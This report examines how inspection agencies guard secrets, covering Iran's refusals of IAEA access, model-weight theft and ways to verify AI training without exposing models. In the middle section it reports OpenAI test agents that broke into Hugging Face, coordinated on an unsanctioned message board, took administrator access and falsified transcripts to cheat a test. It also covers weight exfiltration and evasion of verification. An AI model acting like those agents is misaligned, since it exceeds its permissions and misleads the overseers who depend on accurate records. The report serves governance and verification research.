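The agency warned in January 2026 that without access it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material. Iran answered in a letter of 2 February that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran also said that inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The passages the agency quotes from the letter do not mention leaks.

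The agency then asked to visit the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium and where satellite images showed regular traffic near an entrance. It also asked for the design of the new enrichment plant, and on 18 February offered to examine the design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation if Iran preferred. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time.

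Newsday reported that inspectors visited every undamaged facility at least once between June 2025 and the second war, except a power plant still under construction at Karun. After the second war began, they returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, from 1 to 3 June 2026. In its report of 4 June, the agency said it had received no information on Iran's other declared facilities during the reporting period and could not say where the enriched uranium was. Its last estimate of the stockpile, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

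Later that month Grossi said inspectors would visit Iran. Iran said they could come only after a final deal with the United States, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. In October 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna again cited the secrecy clause of the IAEA Statute.

### Secrecy, security and bargaining

Iran's choice of which sites to open suggests that a general fear of leaks was not its main reason for refusing access. Before the second war it let inspectors into undamaged plants but kept them away from the damaged ones and the highly enriched uranium. A spy would have found more secrets in a working laboratory than in many bombed buildings.

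Physical danger does not fully explain the refusals either. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April 2026, and one attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors still visited in June. Bushehr is an easy site for Iran to open to inspectors, because Russia built the plant and supplied its fuel, and the site holds none of the enriched uranium that Israel and the United States worry about.

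Iran's argument for secrecy is most convincing when applied to its uranium stockpile. An inspection would establish where the material was and whether it had survived, which a government planning another attack would want to know. The Board has asked for a report that includes the locations, and it usually publishes such reports within days, so the information could reach an attacker without anyone breaking a rule. This may be part of what Iran means when it cites its security, although it did not say so in its letter of 2 February.

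The agency could reduce the risk by having inspectors verify the stockpile and report the amount to the Board, while keeping the exact locations in a restricted file in Vienna. The rule that the Board should receive only as much specific information as the agency's task requires would support this, but the Board would have to drop its request for locations. Iran would also have to trust the Secretariat, and it says it does not. It had already withdrawn its acceptance of some inspectors from the three European countries that sponsored resolutions against it, saying it could not fully trust them. Iran pointed out that 125 inspectors remained assigned to the agency's Iran office, but the agency objected that it had lost experienced people.

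Bargaining explains more of the timing of Iran's decisions on inspections than secrecy does. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day the Board passed a hostile resolution, and in June 2026 it made inspections conditional on a deal. A deal might make another attack less likely and bring relief from sanctions, but it would not make the agency's website safer or stop diplomats from talking to Reuters. Access is one of the few things Iran can offer in return, and it is worth more while nobody outside Iran knows how much uranium survived.

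Iran also gave a reason other than leaks for an earlier restriction. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021 and attributed the decision to a law that its parliament had passed after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions. The timing might still suggest a link to leaks, because Iran had sent its note on confidentiality less than three weeks earlier.

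Iran may also be hiding that it has moved the uranium to an undeclared site. A refusal that protects the stockpile from bombing would also conceal a diversion, and inspectors cannot tell from outside which motive Iran has. The agency can only report that it cannot verify the material, as the Board had already found in June 2025, before the bombing began.

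## Whether the agencies' confidentiality rules would protect model weights and training methods

Most of the information that Iran accuses the IAEA of leaking would help an attacker find a building or a person. An AI developer's main secrets, a model's weights and its training methods, are more directly valuable because a thief who copies them has the product itself or the method of making it. The two need different protection because the weights are enormous, while a training method may fit on a few pages.

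### Weights and training methods

A language model computes its replies using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights, which software adjusts repeatedly to make the model better at predicting text or solving problems. Nobody could memorise the trained weights, and a small part of them is useless alone. But anyone with a complete copy, the software to run it and suitable computers can use the model without the developer's knowledge, and can retrain it to remove its safety restrictions.

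Training methods are the choices of data, algorithms, settings and code that a developer makes to produce the weights. In *Trade secrets in the AI era*, a law firm's commentary, Maienza writes that a developer's competitive edge often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in the source code.

An engineer can also describe the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, in a few pages, and a thief needs it to run stolen weights. Developers often treat the architecture as highly sensitive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

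### How long copying takes

A large model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A written training recipe of about 3,000 words takes up roughly 20 kilobytes.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 20 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 kilobit a second | 266 years | 160 seconds |

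At the lower speed, an inspector with a hidden transmitter could send out about 38 megabytes during the 84 hours of a challenge inspection. That is less than 0.004 per cent of the weights, but as much data as 1,890 recipes. Compressing the weights would help somewhat. If one bit per weight were enough for a usable copy, sending them would take about 18 minutes at the higher speed and 33 years at the lower one.

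A developer can therefore protect weights by limiting how fast any data can leave the building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data leaves the protected area where the weights are stored, with the cap depending on the model's size. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

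But customers need data to leave too, and one kilobit a second is only about 20 words of ordinary text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could answer short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. A strict cap is easier to accept in an inspection because a few inspectors need far less output than a company's customers.

A cap on the network does not stop someone from walking out with a terabyte drive in a pocket. The OPCW inspector Ian Henderson gave Highly Protected files to outsiders on a USB drive. The host would have to keep inspectors' devices out of the protected area and search everyone who leaves it, including its own employees. Even then, an inspector might remember the main idea of a training recipe, which could be one sentence about the order in which to present the data.

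### Centrifuges, chemicals and models

The table gives rough judgements of how four kinds of secret compare.

| | Centrifuge design | Chemical process | Model weights | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief still needs | Special materials, precision workshops and many machines | A plant, raw materials and skilled operators | Computers and software to run the model | Data, engineers and a large computing cluster |
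| How soon the copy is useful | Years | Months or years | Hours or days | The next training run |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Partly, by blocking supplies | Partly, through the courts | Hardly, because copies cost almost nothing | No, because nobody can unlearn an idea |
| How long the secret keeps its value | Decades | Often many years | Perhaps a year or two commercially; dangerous abilities last longer | Until rivals find the same method or a better one |

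Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs supports the entries for centrifuges. He left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs taken from a subcontractor of Urenco, and Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the early 1980s. Other governments had several years to restrict the supply of parts, though they did not stop the programme. Khan's network later sold technology based on those designs to Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003, so the designs were still worth buying about 25 years after the theft.

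A thief who stole a model's weights could rent computers and be running the model within days. Governments would have almost no time to respond, so protection has to prevent the theft. A stolen training method is more like a stolen chemical process, because the thief needs their own facilities to use it. The likely thieves are therefore well-equipped companies and governments, which are also the rivals a developer fears most.

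### How secure developers are now

An inspection adds to the existing risk of theft. In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights, which researchers still use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates level 3 as security that can probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as security that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

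Recent evidence suggests that developers have trouble controlling their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other. Agents also gained administrator access to an internal store of software, and falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Anyone tracing a leak would have to rely on similar records, although the falsification was small in scale and the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to steal weights.

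METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs two of those investigators, has also helped test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. Each test lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An international agency that held several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target.

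The most promising approach, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to keep a model's weights at a few monitored sites that are secure even against the developer's own staff. The paper also recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors of one do not learn about the other.

### What European regulators may see

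Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Recital 167 adds national security and classified information. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 places a similar duty on the IAEA.

In late August 2026, the European Commission first used its power to demand information from model developers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. A complete answer to the security questions would help a thief even if it gave no technical detail about the model.

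Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the EU had requested information from more than 30 companies. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), so one regulator may soon hold confidential answers from direct rivals in the United States and China.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It is building secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Running the tests on the developer's computers would be safer than bringing the weights to the Commission's own, which would give it another complete copy to guard.

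### What government institutes and outside evaluators may see

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested an Anthropic model before release and shared the result with its American counterpart. Allies can share test results fairly safely, but under a worldwide treaty the results would also go to rivals.

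Test results can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US institute, now called CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. An agency that found such a flaw would have to tell the developer first and wait until it was fixed before telling its members.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text said so. Hosts have less control over OPCW inspection reports, because they can only propose changes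 to a draft, and the Secretariat decides whether to accept them.

OpenAI also influenced the report by controlling access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports that the visit was originally planned for two days, and that the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The investigators told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. An agency with a treaty right to return would have less reason to worry about that risk.

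In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators in their companies, with access like that of employees. The following month, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

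News reports differ on how Anthropic protects its models' architecture from disclosure. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the architecture is off limits to METR, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact "certain model architecture details" from METR's reports. The difference matters because redacting details from a report hides them from the public but not from METR.

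OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. It said they could see some internal resources, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms vary. One evaluator, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months, and OpenAI may withhold information from it to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

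These terms are still more open than those of 2025, when OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. But a developer that chooses its own evaluators and negotiates their access can refuse any it finds too demanding. A treaty would need to remove that choice but still let the host object to individual inspectors.

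### Minimum information and the owner's label

The agencies' rule that inspectors may request only what they need would protect weights well. If a treaty limited the computing power used for training, inspectors would need to know how much a developer had used, which they could check without a copy of the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader inquiry, in which METR says investigators need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This would not require a copy either, because investigators could run the models and read the transcripts and data on the developer's computers. A treaty could therefore forbid the agency from taking or storing weights.

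Asking only for the minimum information protects training methods less well, because an inspector who has to find out whether training taught a model to deceive people must examine the training. Reuters reports that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. The AI Act handles a similar problem by making access to source code a last resort. Under *Article 74*, national authorities can demand the code of a "high-risk" system only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Inspectors could likewise begin with total figures for a training run and ask to see the code only if doubts remained.

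The OPCW's rules let a government classify its own information, so a careless one could give dangerous model weights a low classification, even though a theft would do much of its harm in other countries. An AI treaty should put weights in the highest category and not let anyone lower that classification.

Owners are more likely to claim too much secrecy for training methods. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act. Nobody at the OPCW can overrule an excessive confidentiality label. METR has the right to dispute redactions at Anthropic in public, and giving inspectors the same right would discourage some abuse. Unlike the OPCW's labels, labels on training methods should also expire after a year or two unless the owner renews them, because rivals often find the same methods or better ones.

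### Need-to-know and the 30-day notice

Nobody at the agency needs a copy of the weights, so nobody should have access to them, and only the few people who need to know the training methods should have access to those. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system much like the OPCW's, with six levels of confidentiality. At METR, only researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

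This helps prevent accidental leaks, but an expert could still learn too much. Few people can judge a developer's training methods, so an international agency might send the same specialists to several companies. They could then carry the best ideas from one company to another, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed a rule against working at two companies at the same time. The agency could similarly use separate teams for different companies, but this would make it harder to notice patterns that appear only when someone compares developers.

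A 30-day notice like the OPCW's would give an AI developer's government time to object to an inspector who owns shares in a rival or used to work for one. But it would be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI's agents started their message board on 8 July 2026, and activity on it had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. The agency could instead give notice of a roster of inspectors each year and send inspectors from it when an incident happens.

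Inspectors' future jobs are a bigger concern than their past ones. A former inspector can use a training method at a new employer without copying any files, so a promise of secrecy is hard to enforce. Inspectors who learn such methods should agree not to work for any AI developer for a fixed period after they leave, and should be paid compensation.

### A company's secrets and a rival government

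The OPCW's rules on distribution would have to change most. Every party to the CWC receives the others' declarations. If an AI treaty copied this rule and required companies to declare their training methods, the US and Chinese governments would each legally receive the methods of the other country's companies. Each government would have a duty to use the information only for verification, but nobody could easily tell whether a national laboratory had also used it. The IAEA distributes information more narrowly, but that would not solve the problem, because a rival government may have a seat on its Board.

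*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each would probably trust its own analysts more than an agency's. But companies in both countries would have to assume that the other government could read anything the inspectors wrote down.

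The safest solution is to keep technical detail out of those records. Governments need to know which sites inspectors visited, how much computing power they found and whether the developer complied. The supporting evidence can stay at the site under two locks, one belonging to the host and one to the agency, in case another government disputes the findings. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence the public report disclosed but, METR says, had no editorial control.

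Companies also need their own rights. Under the OPCW's rules, only a company's government can consent to the release of information or complain about a leak. That government might trade the company's secret for a diplomatic concession, or avoid a complaint that would upset an ally. An AI treaty should therefore require the developer's consent before technical detail leaves the site, and let the developer take disputes to an independent body. A developer's objection should be able to change the inspectors' method, for instance by having them run a test instead of reading the code, but not stop the inspection. Otherwise, a government could use a friendly company to block inspectors.

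Compensation would help too, though no realistic fund could cover the loss of a leading model. AI companies would have good reason to oppose a treaty that, like the CWC's annex, exempted the agency from liability for leaks by its staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against an inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no inspectorate.

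### Investigations and sanctions after a leak

The OPCW's inquiry into the Douma leaks took seven months and did not establish who had sent the assessment to a website. A thief could copy the weights of a large model in 2 hours 20 minutes, and a later investigation could find out how the thief got in but could not retrieve the copies. The first response therefore has to be automatic. Equipment at the site should cut the connection when too much data leaves, and keep its records where neither the inspectors nor the developer's AI agents can alter them.

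Investigators may be unable to prove that a training method leaked, because a rival could have found the same idea independently or hired one of the developer's engineers. The OPCW's category for violations of handling rules would be useful because it does not require proof that information got out. METR already logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

The OPCW's sanctions, such as censure or the loss of provident fund money, would hardly deter someone who could sell a leading model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* refers to criminal penalties for staff who leak, but these work only if a state with jurisdiction prosecutes. An inspector who stole weights for their own government could go home, where prosecution would be unlikely. Physical limits on copying therefore matter more than punishment.

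Strict punishment can also discourage people from telling inspectors what they need to know. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

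An AI treaty should protect employees who answer inspectors' questions truthfully. It should also let an inspector who believes the agency is hiding a danger take the evidence to a designated outside body. The OPCW's rules on breaches contain no such exception. An inspector who could lawfully report a danger would have less reason to leak files. The draft treaty includes protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

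## Techniques for checking AI training without exposing the model

Secrecy rules matter less if inspectors learn little. Researchers have therefore designed ways to check AI training that would show inspectors whether a developer is keeping to an agreement and almost nothing else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, introducing the report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

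### What inspectors would have to confirm

An agreement could ask inspectors to confirm four kinds of claim, and some need much more access than others.

| Claim | What inspectors must see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A site has a stated number of AI chips | The chips, their serial numbers and the layout of the building | Everything the chips are running |
| A training run used a stated amount of computing power | How many chips worked on it, for how long and how intensively | Weights, data and code, if inspectors can measure the chips' activity from outside |
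| Nobody carried out a forbidden run | An account of what every large group of chips was doing, including undeclared ones | The content of permitted work, if a trusted machine can compare it with the declaration |
| A model got a stated score on a test | The score, and evidence of which model produced it | Weights and training methods |

Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and running time gives the most computation they could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In 30 days they can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the treaty allows more than that for a single run, inspectors can clear a month's work at the site just by counting chips. If it allows only 2 × 10^25, they also have to find out how intensively the chips were used. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 10^25, which is within the limit.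 The developer could instead calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, but that would reveal both figures, which interest its rivals.

The hardest claim to confirm is that no forbidden training run has taken place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, splits this problem into accounting for all the computing at known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would not be affected.

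### Managed access in a data centre

Inspectors can count chips by walking along the racks with every screen off and comparing serial numbers with the developer's declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlined a treaty under which each advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and states would report where their chips were. Turning off the screens hides the code, data and results, but inspectors can still see the size of the cluster and the cabling between chips, from which an expert might work out how the developer divides up a training run. Inspectors also need to know that they have seen every room. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes, and the RAND paper suggests doing the same at data centres.

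The host may want to cover its networking equipment or an unreleased chip to protect its own designs, but a cover could also hide a rack of undeclared chips. As in a chemical inspection, the host should then offer other evidence, such as a measurement of the equipment's power draw.

Inspectors would leave their phones, laptops and storage devices outside, and use equipment the host had already examined. This stops them from photographing a screen or copying weights. The RAND paper describes a stricter arrangement for rooms where an inspectorate's staff analyse a developer's data. Someone the developer trusts controls an outer room, checks people as they leave and makes sure monitors show only what they should. Shielding can block radio signals. Someone could still bribe the guards, but developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

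Reading documents on the premises keeps them out of the agency's files but does little to protect a training recipe that an expert can remember. If total figures are not enough, an AI program could read the full settings and report only its conclusion. The RAND paper points out that the program's operators could then wipe its memory, which nobody can do to a human inspector. But both sides would have to trust the program, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a reason for caution.

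Inspectors can also test a model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer sees the questions and could train its next model on them, which would make later scores meaningless. A rival who obtained enough of the answers could use them to train a cheaper imitation, so the host would want to limit their number. Inspectors cannot tell from the answers alone whether they are testing the model that customers use or a better-behaved substitute.

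Some restrictions make it unnecessary to inspect what the chips are computing. Chips usually have to exchange much more data when they train a large model together than when they run a finished one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the connections between chips so that existing AI services could continue but large training runs could not. This would protect the developer's secrets, but it would also prevent the developer from using those chips for large training runs that are permitted.

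### Committing to records and re-running samples

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs by repeating small parts of them. Later proposals have developed the idea.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records the data and settings it used between snapshots.
2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of every snapshot and record, and publishes the fingerprints. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
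3. Inspectors then pick segments of the run at random.
4. The developer sends the snapshots and records for those segments to a computer that both sides trust, which checks them against the fingerprints.
5. The computer repeats each segment from its first snapshot and compares the outcome with the next snapshot.
6. Only the result, a pass or a fail, leaves the computer, which then deletes the files.

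The developer has to publish the fingerprints before it learns which segments the inspectors will check, or it could prepare false records for the rest. It should also add a random number to any short record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise an inspector who knew that a setting had one of 100 possible values could compute all 100 fingerprints and see which one matched the published fingerprint.

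If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the inspectors draw 300 independently, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment. To have the same chance of catching a developer that has falsified only 0.1 per cent, they need about ten times as many draws.

Repeating the samples takes little computing. If a developer divides a 90-day run on 10,000 chips into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 2,700 chip-days, or nine days on a trusted cluster of 300 similar chips. Storage is a bigger burden. Saving a snapshot of 1.05 trillion weights for each segment, at one byte per weight, would fill 105,000 terabytes. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would cut the storage to a tenth, but the cluster would need 90 days to repeat 300 of them.

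Sampling segments, like choosing buildings at random, can easily miss a small violation. If only ten of the 100,000 segments are false, checking 300 at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Ten segments could not conceal a large training run, but they might be enough to teach a model something the treaty forbids.

A developer might also invent records of a run that never took place, to hide what its chips were really doing. The RAND paper warns that some invented records could pass a partial re-run, so inspectors would need further tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests testing whether each model snapshot has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. It also suggests having individual chips occasionally save the contents of their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. In 2025 the paper estimated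 that this was one to five years away.

### Mismatched results and the trusted computer

Two runs of the same training segment can give slightly different weights even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Thousands of chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over many steps.

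The trusted computer therefore cannot compare hashes of the two results, since even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. It could instead accept any result within a measured margin. *OVIG* (2026) proposes this for a customer who hires another company to train a model. A committee repeats random parts of the run, and the company gets paid only if all of them fall within the margin. However, the customer has to publish the starting model, the data and the training method, so a developer with secrets could not use the scheme as it stands. A margin also lets a dishonest developer make small changes undetected.

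The alternative is to remove the differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that finished models can already give identical results if the chips, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software designed to make results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

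Identical results require identical chips, which makes it harder to decide who should build the trusted computer. The RAND paper suggests that the inspecting side supply and run it, while the developer controls what leaves the building. But if American inspectors used chips from a Chinese developer's supplier, they would worry that the supplier had tampered with them. They could ask the developer to convert its code for chips they trusted, but the results would no longer match exactly. Software that imitates the original chips would avoid both problems, but an expert interviewed for the RAND paper estimated that it would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chips themselves.

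Engineers have tested some of these ideas on small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that summarises the weights after every training step, adds the summary to a signed record and repeats some steps at random. For a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to 107 days. These increases are modest, but the system assumes that the developer cannot forge the program that signs the record, which is a strong assumption if a government is helping the developer. The person checking the record also needs a copy of the final model, so a treaty agency would have to do the checking on the developer's premises.

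### Undeclared work and hidden computers

Re-running declared work shows whether it happened as described, but a developer could leave a forbidden run out of its records. Inspectors would therefore also need to know whether the chips did any undeclared work.

The electricity a chip uses gives a clue to what it is computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson trained the detection software on declared work alone, and it raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In two earlier studies that Kimpson describes, the software was also trained on examples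 of AI training. It recognised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent for one kind of disguise that was not among the examples.

Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, they will usually notice the mistake because the monitor will raise constant false alarms. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training, and inspectors would have no sign that it had failed. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. In a large data centre, even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. At one every 8.8 hours for each chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them.

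The sensor needs no access to weights or code. A detailed recording might still reveal something about the developer's training method, so inspectors should analyse it at the site and take away only a record of any alarms.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A device at the boundary would fingerprint all of it and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the developer stored the data. If the inspectors later challenged a fingerprint, the developer would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that it was consistent with the declared work.

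This design needs no processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the developer can check that only fingerprints get out. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines them so that neither side controls the result.

The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret run out of the data centre, but would not prevent the run. Some information could still escape through small variations in a model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs practical tests.

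These techniques help only if inspectors know that a data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most focused more on monitored sites than on hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden computers will be the first task to become unworkable as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

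Sales records can fill part of the gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It found which buildings house the chips for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. New chips are easier to follow because very few companies can make them. Inspectors could register each one at the factory and track it to a declared data centre, but chips that buyers hid before the treaty began would stay hidden.

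### Protected processors

Some chips encrypt everything they hold in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, so a developer and an inspector can each confirm what the software will do before sending it anything secret.

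In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used this method to test a commercial model. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and MLCommons, which develops tests for AI, supplied private questions from its safety benchmark. The weights and the questions were encrypted and sent separately to a protected Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The evaluators received the overall scores without seeing the weights, and Google did not see the questions. Each side could also hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test with its own questions. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute had used only GPT-2, an old model, and a five-row sample of test data.

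The method keeps the questions secret, which solves the main problem with ordinary queries. Inspectors could also have the software fingerprint the weights to check that they were testing the model customers use. But a test of a finished model does not show how the developer trained it. Trask and colleagues say the method requires less than 5 per cent more computing, though they took this figure from a 2023 source rather than measuring it in the pilot.

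The test is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturers do not conspire. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators had to rely mainly on the manufacturers. That may be good enough for a commercial test, but a Chinese inspector at an American data centre would have more reason to worry, because the US government might pressure all the companies involved. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips, and manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws after selling the chips. The RAND paper estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

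Protected chips could also sign records of training. The RAND paper describes certificates that would identify the code and data that produced a model, and reports that a limited version already exists. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs the fingerprints it records during training, but it handles only relatively simple tasks with tables and images. A certificate for one model does not cover other work on the same chips, so inspectors would also need to know that the operator could not delete or withhold certificates.

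### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses one to prove how well a secret model performs on a test. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The inspector then chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer runs the model on the texts and produces a score, with a proof that it came from the committed weights. The inspector can check the proof in less than half a second.

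Proving that a model passed a test takes far less computing than proving how someone trained it. The table includes Kaizen, an older system whose computing requirements Liang and colleagues report, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers limited changes to an existing model.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of training | Image classifier with 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
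| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step that adjusts a small set of added weights | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
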